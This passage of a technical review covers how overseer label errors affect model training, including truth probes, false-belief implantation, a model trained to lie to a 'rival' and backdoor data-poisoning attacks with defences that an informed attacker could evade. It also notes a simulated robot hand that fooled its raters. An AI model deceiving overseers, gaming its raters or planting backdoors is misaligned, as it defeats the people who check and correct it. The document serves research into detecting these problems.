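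Optimists also argue that language models get most of their abilities from pretraining and that fine-tuning on human ratings changes them only a little, so the models have less opportunity to learn the raters' mistakes. Pessimists think that pretraining on human text makes those mistakes easier to predict. They also worry that a system searching for outputs that people will rate highly could seek out the cases where people are wrong. In an early example, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

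The pessimists have the stronger argument on the narrow point about noise. A model's tolerance of random errors is good evidence about how it handles slips, but little evidence about how it handles kinds of question on which most labels are wrong. It doesn't follow that such questions are common, or that a model can't resist the labels on them. Both are empirical matters that digit experiments can't settle.

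### The same distinction in preference data

Developers often train chatbots on comparisons in which a person has chosen the better of two responses. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out how errors change what a model learns from these choices. Let η be the probability that careful judgement would favour response A, and ε the probability that the recorded choice is the opposite of the careful one. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the probability of a recorded choice for A is

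q = (1 − ε) × η + ε × (1 − η)

They study direct preference optimization, or DPO, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. With enough data, DPO learns a preference for A of ln(q / (1 − q)), when the correct one would be ln(η / (1 − η)). Rearranging the formula for q makes the consequence easier to see:

q − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε) × (η − 0.5)

Random errors weaken a preference but never reverse it if their rate is below 50%. If annotators choose wrongly on a random 20% of comparisons, ε is 0.2, so when η is 0.9, q is 0.74 and the model still favours A. If they are instead always wrong on one recognisable fifth of the comparisons and always right on the rest, the average error rate is the same, but the model learns the wrong preferences on that fifth.

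It is hard to say how many recorded preferences are wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding doubtful labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 48% of SHP and 39% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about which responses are more helpful or harmless. It flagged only 1 to 6% of the other three.

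The 39% is not an error rate, because the tool apparently evaluated each response separately: it examined 321,600 items, about twice the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF's training set. A good response that lost to a better one would then have a "bad" label that looks wrong in isolation, even though the comparison was right. In Min and colleagues' random sample of Anthropic's comparisons, reviewers judged only 13% mislabelled. A tool that flags labels inconsistent with the rest would also tend to miss errors that follow a shared rule.

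Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested whether suspicious preferences are wrong by reversing them. They trained a reward model on the original human choices, then flipped every choice where the trained model still scored the rejected response higher. They flipped 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. This is close to a direct test of learning speed, because the flipped labels are the ones the model hadn't fitted by the end of training.

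They then trained chatbots on both versions and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their responses with those of a chatbot that had not been trained on preferences. On HH-RLHF, flipping raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7%. On TL;DR it rose only from 59.4% to 60.2%, which is within the sampling error for a test of 4,000 prompts. Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. That is plausible for HH-RLHF, but the flipped data was also more consistent and so easier to learn from, and Claude may favor some of the same kinds of response as the reward model.

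If annotators follow a bad rule, flipping the labels that a reward model disagrees with could make the data worse. Suppose annotators usually choose the longer response. The reward model learns to do the same, then disagrees with the minority of labels that correctly favor the shorter response. Flipping those labels would remove the best evidence against the rule. A model's disagreement with its own training labels can't reveal this bias, but influence scores can if the trusted set is suitable.

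Another experiment with RLTHF shows that a model may correct few label errors without human help. RLTHF normally starts with labels from a language model, trains a reward model on them, and has people relabel some of the comparisons that the reward model marks as doubtful. It then trains a new reward model and repeats. On HH-RLHF, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Five rounds of the same filtering without human labels raised it only to 75.7%. The researchers had flipped 25% of the human choices and counted the flipped versions as correct, so the figures partly measure agreement with an earlier reward model. Still, the contrast suggests that the filtering was useful mainly for deciding which labels people should check.

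### Learning where an overseer goes wrong

Instead of discarding or flipping labels, a developer could try to model the overseer's errors. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate error probability ε for each comparison. Their method, FA-DPO, can base the estimate on the lengths of the two responses, how probable the chatbot finds them, and how strongly it favours one over the other. If p is the probability that the chatbot gives to the recorded choice being right, the loss becomes

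loss = −ln[(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 0.2, so the label contradicts what the chatbot favours. Ordinary training pushes the chatbot toward the label with strength 1 − p = 0.8. If ε is 0.2, the push falls to 0.3. If ε is 0.9, it becomes −0.17, so training moves the chatbot slightly away from the label.

To test this, they flipped choices in UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot responses, according to a rule based on the same kinds of features. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, and measured how often it preferred the better response in test comparisons with no added errors:

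| Choices flipped | Ordinary DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% |

The improvement is large, but the test favoured the method. In the runs with added errors, FA-DPO could use only the length features, but these were among the features that had determined which choices to flip. Real annotators might be swayed by a confident tone or an appeal to their politics, and FA-DPO has no feature for either.

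A deeper problem is that replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε in the formula leaves the loss unchanged. For example, the expression in brackets is 0.74 both when p is 0.9 and ε is 0.2 and when p is 0.1 and ε is 0.8. The labels alone therefore can't distinguish a chatbot that is right about a fairly reliable overseer from one that is wrong about an unreliable overseer, because they fit both equally well.

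FA-DPO gets this from the early part of training. It fits the error estimates first, while the chatbot has learned general patterns but not yet the errors, and then trains the estimates and the chatbot together. In a test on a different dataset with 20% of choices flipped, accuracy was 97–99% with this warm-up and 77–85% without it. So the order in which a model learns can help identify systematic errors, provided it learns the correct pattern first. The period before it learns the errors may be brief, as it was for the students who quickly picked up errors on long prompts.

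Other methods use the course of training more directly. Qu and colleagues describe MetaPO, which weights each comparison by how the model's preference between the two responses grows and fluctuates during training, and by how far the model has moved from its starting point. Their own method needs no trusted labels. It favours weights that keep the chatbot's preferences stable when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. But they tested it with random errors, and a chatbot that always prefers the longer response would pass the same check.

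### Looking for the truth without labels

If the overseer's labels are wrong in a regular way, developers might prefer to find out what the model believes without using labels, then compare those beliefs with the labels. Unsupervised elicitation methods attempt this. One of them, contrast-consistent search, makes two copies of a question, adds "yes" to one and "no" to the other, and looks for a direction in the model's activations along which the two copies get confident and opposite scores. A direction that tracks truth would fit, because a claim and its denial can't both be true, but so would one that tracks any other feature a text either has or lacks, such as being left-wing.

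In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on tasks where another feature might stand out more than the truth. They also tested probes trained on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger. All the methods used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters that had received only pretraining.

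In one task, the methods had to identify which of two solutions to a school maths problem was correct. When the researchers added a character to the prompt who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2. The methods seem to have picked up whatever feature the model represented most prominently, and these models represented someone's agreement more prominently than punctuation or tense.

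The result was worse with political statements. When the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods produced answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The result was similar with online comments. Most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked only about sexual explicitness.

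An elicitation method can pick up the same features that bias human overseers. If annotators favour answers that agree with them, and the method picks up agreement instead of truth, the supposed belief will match the wrong label. Comparing the two would then reveal no conflict, even if the model represents the correct answer elsewhere in its activations.

Unbalanced training data was another problem. In a task about detecting malicious computer commands, 99 or 100% of the training examples were safe, as might happen in practice. No method that learned from those examples had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained on the easy questions instead reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Many methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as they were about maths.

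Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes, and mixing the unsupervised methods with training on easy questions. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, so the confidence term that worked well for GPT-4 might do better. Developers would struggle to find out, because they would mostly want these methods for questions on which they have no correct labels.

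## What the model still represents after it has fitted the label

A low loss shows that a model now gives the label a high probability, but it doesn't show whether the label has replaced the answer the model used to give, or whether the model still computes that answer internally and outputs the label anyway.

The loss depends only on the final scores, so it can be the same whether or not the middle layers still represent the correct answer. In a Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the network computes the scores from the final total. Suppose there are two possible answers, the middle layers put the correct one 5 points ahead, and the last layer adds 12 points to a false label. (This leaves out a rescaling step.) The label finishes 7 points ahead, with a loss of ln(1 + e^−7), or about 0.0009. The loss would be identical if the middle layers had scored the two answers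 equally and the last layer had added only 7 points to the label. The gradient is nearly zero in both cases, so further training on the label would do little to erase the correct answer from the middle layers in the first case.

### A correct sum behind a wrong label

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied this in small Transformers that learned four-digit addition from scratch. They generated 40,000 training sums and gave 5% of them a random wrong answer that differed from the true sum in every digit. For example, 3012 + 2473 is 5485, but the label was 7143. No rule of addition produces such a label, so the networks had to memorise it.

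By about step 4,000, the network gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although those answers never appeared in its training data. From about step 5,000, it began to memorise the wrong labels and give those instead. By the end of training, it had fitted nearly all the labels, right and wrong, but still answered nearly all new sums correctly.

Du and colleagues then examined the finished network with the logit lens, which converts the running total at a middle layer into answer scores as if that layer were the last. They focused on the first digit of the answer, which is 5 for the true sum in the example and 7 for the label. On mislabelled sums, the correct digit had the highest score at layer 2 about 50% of the time, and the label's digit about 10% of the time, which is roughly chance. One layer later, at the end of the network, the figures were about 0% and 100%. When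 the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the network completed the rest of the correct answer almost perfectly.

The network stored the wrong labels as small exceptions to its rule. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The sum 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but its label was 6108. After memorisation, the neuron's activation on that sum dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, but its broad pattern of responses remained, with some added noise. When Du and colleagues restored the activations from before memorisation, the network's fit to the wrong labels fell sharply and its accuracy on new sums rose to 100%. Liu and Lu recovered the rule for modular addition from networks trained with 80% wrong labels, which is also consistent with networks storing wrong labels as exceptions to a rule.

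A second task tested whether the network still needed its correct reasoning to produce a wrong label. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", a network has to find Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. When the researchers removed information about the middle person (here, Drew) from the activations, the memorised wrong answers also became much less probable, even though a network could memorise a wrong label without identifying that person. The correct final answer was harder to read than in the addition task. A probe found it for a little over 30% of the mislabelled questions, while guessing would find it for 5%.

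Training favoured keeping the rule in these networks because it fitted the other 95% of the training set. An isolated fact might not survive so well. A fine-tuning set may have no other examples that depend on Volvo making the B58 bus, so a false label about it could overwrite the fact without raising the loss on the rest of the set. The networks were also tiny and had no pretraining.

### Wrong answers for Bob, right answers for Alice

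Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied a similar question in pretrained models, using errors that follow a rule. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The label was correct if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and followed a false rule if "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for instance, Bob's rule counted a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

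The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They measured how much of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts a probe recovered, much as Burns and colleagues did with accuracy. The best kind of probe recovered 89%, and 75% when trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked whatever the model was about to output.

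Learning speed is least useful for detecting label errors that follow a rule, so it is encouraging that Mallen and colleagues found the truth was still represented inside models that had learned such rules. They didn't record learning times.

However, their training data made this easier. The same run trained the model on both Bob's errors and Alice's correct answers to the same kind of question, so the model had to keep telling right answers from wrong ones. An overseer who is always wrong about some subject provides no correct answers about it.

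### How deeply a false fact takes hold

A model can also adopt a false fact to different degrees. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) calls this belief depth and measures it by checking whether a model uses the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly, whether it sticks to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for true statements.

Their most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning. They had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents that took a false fact for granted, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of them mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test the trained model, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told it that its recent training had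 been false, and had another model argue with it over four turns.

Plausible false facts mostly survived these tests. Facts supplied only in a prompt affected the model's work, but the model abandoned them when challenged, and editing single facts directly in the weights rarely produced a coherent belief. Even training on synthetic documents only partly instilled blatant falsehoods. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A low loss on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of how the model will treat the same fact elsewhere.

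An overseer's labels are usually much shorter than these documents. Slocum and colleagues found that a fact generalised better from varied documents than from paraphrases of a single description. If the same holds for labels, repeating one short answer may change the model's output more than its other beliefs.

The evidence from inside the model depended on how the probes were trained. A standard probe, trained on general true and false statements, usually scored the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes specifically to separate the false ones from everything true. These probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly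 earlier events.

A detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the stricter probe partly picked up traces of that wording.

### Training a model against its beliefs

A conflict between a label and what the model believes, if it survives training, may also affect how the model behaves elsewhere. In *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues tested whether training a model on harmless answers that it represents as false makes it misaligned in unrelated conversations, as training on insecure code can.

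They worked mainly with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and four kinds of question: school maths, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. To vary how wrong the answers were, they had the model write a wrong answer to each question and then rewrite it three times, making it worse each time. Another model scored every answer for wrongness, and the researchers divided the answers into five levels. Two examples, written by a smaller Qwen model, give an idea of the range:

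| Level | Maths problem (correct answer 108) | Where is the Eiffel Tower? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | Madrid |
| 3 | 324 | London |
| 5 | 240 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

The levels are rough, since London is hardly a worse answer than Madrid, but the ends of the scale clearly differ. Before fine-tuning, answers from the higher levels were also easier for the model to distinguish from the truth.

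They then used LoRA to fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each level, and asked each copy unrelated questions designed to reveal misalignment. In maths, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four areas, misalignment correlated strongly with how little the original model had believed the training answers. General knowledge scores mostly held up, so the misaligned answers weren't simply due to a general loss of ability.

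After training, the models gave wrong answers when they had to write their own answers to new questions. But when the researchers offered the true answer alongside wrong ones as multiple-choice options, the models still gave the true one a higher probability, so training had not fully removed their preference for it.

#### Twelve single facts

Few developers would train a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is floating in the sea, so Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran a more realistic test in which they changed one fact at a time. They chose 12 facts that the original model clearly believed, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and created training answers based on a false version of each.

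To measure how much of the original belief remained, they used a truth probe on statements of both versions:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

The surviving belief is positive if the probe still scores true statements above false ones on average, and negative if it now scores the false ones higher. For example, if the true statements average 1.5, the false ones average 0.5, and the standard deviation is 0.5, the surviving belief is 2.

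All the models asserted the false fact in their answers, but they differed in how much of their original belief survived. Models with more surviving belief were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. The 0.96 figure excludes a false claim about Pluto, which made the model more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict.

The researchers also taught each false fact in two ways. For one dataset, they told the model that a claim was false but instructed it to answer as if the claim were true and never admit that it wasn't. For the other, they gave the model a coherent story in which the claim was true, along with the claim's consequences. They removed these instructions before training, so the fine-tuned models saw only questions and answers.

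Models trained on the story version usually came to rank the falsehood above the truth. For 11 of the 12 facts, they were also less misaligned than models trained on the instructed version. Even when models still believed the truth to the same degree, misalignment rose more slowly with the story version, so something besides surviving belief must affect misalignment.

Llama Guard flagged as unsafe at most 2.25% of the answers in any false-fact dataset, but over 75% of those in datasets of bad medical and financial advice. Internal measures of traits such as dishonesty responded to both kinds of false data but didn't reliably show which would do more harm. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test gradient-based filters.

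#### Does surviving belief cause the misalignment?

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that misalignment comes from the inconsistency between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true. The comparison of the two datasets supports this, because the false claim is the same in both. But the answers differ, and the fine-tuned model could be learning from their style, since a model may write slightly differently when it represents its answers as false. A word-count classifier could tell the two kinds of answer apart 89% of the time, but only 60% for a fact it hadn't trained on. That makes vocabulary shared across facts an unlikely explanation, but doesn't rule out subtler differences.

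The probe results from the two experiments are also hard to reconcile. In the experiment with five levels of wrong answers, misalignment rose as the answers became more wrong, while the probe became worse at separating them from the truth. In the experiment with 12 facts, misalignment was highest for the facts where the probe still separated truth from falsehood best. The evidence that models in the five-level experiment still favoured the truth comes from the multiple-choice probabilities, not the probe. The conclusion therefore depends on whether we measure belief with the probe or with those probabilities.

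If the explanation is right, a model might also learn to repeat an honest overseer's correction without accepting it. The experiments used only false updates, so they did not test this.

### What a finished loss curve can hide

*Knowingly Wrong* measured belief but doesn't report how long the models took to fit each fact, so it doesn't show whether facts with more surviving belief were slower to learn. Clemente and colleagues compared fitting times for contradicting and novel facts without measuring whether the old belief survived inside the model.

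Learning speed measures how much training it takes to change a model's output, while a probe applied afterwards measures what information remains in its activations. The addition networks learned their wrong labels late and kept much of the correct computation. A model that learns Bob's rule may fit his labels early and still represent the truth, while a model trained on a coherent false story may also fit its labels early but lose the original belief. The final loss could be close to zero in all three cases.

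Developers who look only at the end of the loss curve could therefore miss a conflict that was visible earlier in training, so they need to save losses during the run. To detect a conflict that never appears in the loss, they need another measure, such as a probe or a differently worded question.

Researchers could measure learning time and surviving belief on the same labels to see whether the two are related. They could select false labels with equal starting probabilities, record when the model learned each one, and then compare the probe's scores for the true and false answers. If slowly learned labels left more surviving belief, learning speed could be a simple way to decide where a probe is worth using. If there was no relationship, fast learning would not show that the model had accepted a label. The equations for learning speed can't predict the result, because they describe changes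 in the output scores and not whether the network erases the old answer or overrides it.

### Can a probe be trusted after fine-tuning?

All of this depends on the probe still measuring truth after training. If every label used to train a probe is correct, and the model always answers correctly, a probe for the truth and a probe for the model's answer have exactly the same training data. This is similar to the problem of distinguishing the direct translator from the human simulator.

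*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe for the truth can fail badly on conversations unlike those it was trained on. A prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally but reverse for a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time, then trained a probe to read the true value using only conversations with the ally. On conversations with the rival, the probe's AUC at the final layer was 0.006, meaning it almost always scored a conversation with a true value of 0 above one with a true value of 1.

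It would be easy to conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth. But with two possible values, the answer given to the rival is always the opposite of the true one, which means that

AUC for the expected answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

The same probe therefore had an AUC of 0.994 for the answer the model was supposed to give. When Jayabahu trained a new probe on conversations with both ally and rival, its AUC for the truth was 1.000. The new probe had about twice as many training examples, so the different mix of conversations may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may only have detected a stored copy of it.

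To avoid this mistake, researchers need examples where the true answer and the model's output differ. Jayabahu points out that someone monitoring an unknown liar may not have such examples. Developers checking an overseer could create some by planting labels they know are false. After the model fits these labels, a probe trained on the true answers could no longer succeed just by tracking the model's output. The probe would still have to generalise from the planted errors to the overseer's real ones.

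#### One probe or a new one each time

Researchers must also choose between keeping the probe they trained before fine-tuning and training a new one afterwards. Jayabahu compared these options in Llama-3.1-8B by changing the prompt rather than the model's weights. For one prompt, a newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.080 on the rival's conversations, while a probe kept from another prompt had an AUC of 0.986. Both scored perfectly on the ally's conversations, so the usual check on held-out examples would not have revealed a problem.

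Keeping the old probe isn't always better than training a new one. When Jayabahu moved a probe to a version of the task in which Gemma had to work out the secret value by comparing two numbers, the probe's AUC fell as low as 0.282, while a new probe reached 1.000. A drop in an old probe's score may mean that the model still represents the truth but fine-tuning changed how, and a change in a new probe's score may come from the probe rather than the model. Reporting both scores at least shows when they disagree.

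The training method can matter too. In Mallen and colleagues' harder test, which trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, the best probe recovered 76% of the gap in models trained with LoRA and 69% in fully fine-tuned models. *Knowingly Wrong* used only LoRA, so its measurements might differ with full fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can raise a probe's score without making the model's representation of honesty any clearer. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that after five models were fine-tuned on incorrect answers, probes separated honest from dishonest conditions with an AUC 0.162 to 0.275 higher than before. The increase may reflect a clearer representation of honesty, or only traces of the fine-tuning.

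*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that probes transfer weakly between datasets and are sensitive to paraphrases and typing errors. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on other kinds of truth and falsehood failed to detect when Llama-3.3-70B lied to agree with a user, though the probes transferred better in models that had received only pretraining. A probe used to check an overseer could therefore miss falsehoods that the model learns because the overseer rewards agreement.

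#### Reading doubt instead of truth

Another approach is to look for signs that a model internally marks a statement as false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) did this in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, while trying to build a model that would believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B mainly on documents about roughly a thousand facts, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and then tested it on new facts.

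To check for hidden doubt, Sutradhar and Roger translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted how many of the top ten were words like "false" or "mistaken". When the original model had just read a false fact in the tag, the average count was 0.534, compared with 0.007 for a true fact. In the trained model, the counts were 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones. Because fine-tuning might have changed the activations so that the translation no longer worked, they refitted it to each trained model. The difference between false and true facts remained tiny.

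This makes a simple measurement failure less likely, but it doesn't show that the model believed each fact. Training also reduced the signs of doubt about false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34 on a separate set of statements, so some of the change was a general loss of doubt. The count also didn't predict which false facts this trained model would keep defending after a user challenged it twice.

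A larger model behaved differently. After training, Qwen3.6-27B, the model used in *Knowingly Wrong*, acted on the false fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt as its source, so it was mostly following the tag. The smaller model's results may therefore be a poor guide to what stronger models come to believe.

Jayabahu also tested whether a model uses the truth that a probe finds. He added the successful probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied to the rival, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful at any strength he tested. Du and colleagues have stronger evidence that a model uses what it represents, because removing the middle person from the activations also damaged the memorised answers. Researchers could try a similar test for an overseer's labels by removing the apparent trace of the old answer and checking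 whether the model's behaviour on related questions changes.

Measures of belief also become less trustworthy once developers train on them. Sutradhar and Roger added a training stage that rewarded the smaller model for acting on the false fact without mentioning the prompt, even in its written reasoning. The model's measured rate of belief rose, but they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention where the fact came from.

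## Labels and models that manipulate the signal

Learning speed can also mislead developers if the overseer or the model manipulates it. An overseer who knows that developers recheck slowly learned labels can supply false ones that the model learns quickly. Evidence for this comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker changes part of a training set to control how the trained model behaves. A model might also distort its own learning speed, but there is much less evidence for that.

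### False labels with a planted trigger

Most poisoning attacks are meant to create a backdoor. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph, to some training examples and usually gives them all the same label. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's label when the trigger appears.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. Many of these attacks use false labels, but the poisoned images share a trigger, so learning one false label helps the model learn the others, as with the overseer's errors on long questions.

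A filter that removes only the slowest-learned examples would keep nearly all of these poisoned images. If they make up 10% of a training set and the filter removes the slowest 20%, all of them clean, the poisoned share rises to 12.5%. Developers therefore need to inspect the labels a model learns fastest as well as those it learns slowest.

Simply discarding the fastest ones did not work for Li and colleagues. Some poisoned images still had a high loss, and some attacks succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images. If training continues for long enough, many clean images reach a low loss too. Their method therefore widens the gap before it isolates anything:

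1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, train normally on any image whose loss is above 0.5 (a label probability below 0.61), but reverse the training step for any image whose loss is lower. This holds most clean images near 0.5, while poisoned ones tend to fall below it because their loss drops so fast.
2. Set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. For the other 80 epochs, train normally on the remaining 99% and raise the loss on the 1%, so that the network unlearns the backdoor.

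Li and colleagues tested this with half or more of the training set poisoned. At 50%, every attack succeeded 100% of the time without a defence. With only 1% of the images isolated, the success rates were:

| Attack | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a small patch) | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Trojan | 16.1% | 29.3% |
| Blend (a second image mixed in) | 27.3% | 62.3% |
| Dynamic (a trigger that varies by image) | 25.7% | 69.4% |

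At a 50% poisoning rate, the defence lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 5 percentage points. Isolating about 500 images could counteract some 25,000 because all the poisoned images depended on the same link between a trigger and a label. An overseer's false labels on unrelated facts share no such link, so unlearning a false label about an actress's mother tongue would not counteract one about a bus manufacturer.

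### Filtering at both ends

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) compared seven attacks and found that networks learned the poisoned images faster than clean images in some attacks and more slowly in others. In one attack, where the trigger was random noise blended into the image, the network learned the poisoned images slowly if there were few of them and quickly if there were many.

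Their defence, BaDLoss, adapts the reference groups of *Metadata Archaeology*. It includes 250 images known to be clean in the training set and records every image's loss for 30 epochs. An image's score is its average distance from the 50 clean loss trajectories nearest to its own, where the distance between trajectories a and b is

distance = √( sum over epochs t of (a_t − b_t)² )

BaDLoss discards the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. With all seven attacks present in CIFAR-10, this cut their average success rate to 8.0%, compared with an average of 64.5% for the other defences. But the poisoned images made up about 8% of the data, so at least four in five of the discarded images were clean.

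The distance is less sensitive to unusually fast learning than to unusually slow learning, because a loss can't fall below zero. If example A from the data map is the clean reference, the slowly learned example B is 4.1 away from it, but even an example with zero loss from the first epoch would be only 0.42 away. Measuring unusually fast and unusually slow learning separately might catch more of the fast examples while discarding less clean data.

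Alex and colleagues also tested Anti-Backdoor Learning against one attack at a time. On CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded 81% of the time on average with this defence and 79% with none. Li and colleagues had poisoned 10% of the images in their main tests, while the seven attacks used by Alex and colleagues together accounted for about 8%. The model may not have learned the smaller attacks fast enough for the method to isolate them.

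### False labels learned at an ordinary speed

A two-sided filter still misses false labels that the model learns about as fast as correct ones. If the model learns images with a noise trigger more slowly than normal when there are few of them and faster when there are many, then at some number in between it should learn them at about normal speed. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker could exploit this.

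If false and correct labels produce the same distribution of loss trajectories, no score computed from those trajectories can separate them. A filter that uses such a score and discards 40% of the correct labels will also discard 40% of the false ones, which is no better than choosing at random. The remaining false labels may still be enough for an attack to succeed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the success of a backdoor attack on a language model depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and hardly on their share of the data.

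A model can also learn false labels at an ordinary speed even when nobody planned it. The model may have only a weak opinion on the question, or the overseer's other labels may happen to support the false one.

### Combining speed with other evidence

Later defences use learning speed to find a few likely poisoned examples and then look for others that resemble them. Chen, Wu and Zhou start by treating the 1% of images with the lowest loss as poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as clean (*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, 2023). They find the parts of the network whose activations differ most between the two groups, use them to sort the whole dataset, add the newly identified clean images to the clean group, and repeat. On CIFAR-10, this caught 99.95% of poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean ones.

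The method starts by assuming that the slowest-learned 20% of examples are clean. That would be a poor assumption for checking an overseer, because scattered false labels tend to be in that group, and the method would use many of them as its model of clean data.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to text in *SEEP*. They fine-tuned BERT for three epochs on data in which 20% of the examples were poisoned, and scored each example by averaging 1 / (1 − p) over the epochs, where p is the probability the model gave to the example's label. This score magnifies small differences between probabilities near 1, so 0.99 gives 100 and 0.999 gives 1,000. They took the highest-scoring 1% as seeds, then repeatedly added the examples whose internal representations were closest to those already chosen.

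When the trigger was an inserted sentence, removing film reviews by their learning speed score alone reduced the attack's success rate to 4.1%. When the trigger was a pattern of synonym substitutions, the attack still succeeded 95.6% of the time, probably because BERT took longer to learn the link between the subtler trigger and the label. Adding the search for similar examples reduced that rate to 29.4%. Anti-Backdoor Learning was inconsistent on text, stopping rare-word triggers but not synonym substitutions on film reviews, and synonym substitutions but not rare-word triggers on news articles.

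SEEP assumes that the model's internal representations of poisoned examples are similar to each other and different from those of clean examples. This is likely when the poisoned examples share a trigger, but false answers to unrelated questions may not have anything in common.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, dispense with both speed and comparisons between examples. They compute one example's gradient for the final layer of Llama 2 7B, which turns internal activations into token scores, and split it into 16 independent directions. If s_j is the share of the total strength in direction j, then the score is

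score = −(sum over the 16 directions of s_j × ln s_j) / ln 16

The score is near zero when one direction dominates and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because each one teaches both the ordinary task and the link to the trigger. Across four question-answering datasets and four attacks, the filter caught every poisoned example, and no attack succeeded afterwards. On one dataset, the filter's reported F1 scores imply that only 54 to 58% of the flagged examples were poisoned.

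The high scores may have a simpler explanation in the length of the answers. All four attacks lengthened the answers by adding the same invitation to click a link. Each token contributes one direction to this layer's gradient, so if the loss covers only the answer, a six-token answer can score at most ln 6 / ln 16, or 0.65. That is below the 0.7 threshold that the method uses when the scores don't form two clear groups. At that threshold, the method could then never flag a short false label such as "BMW", however strongly the label contradicted the model's beliefs.

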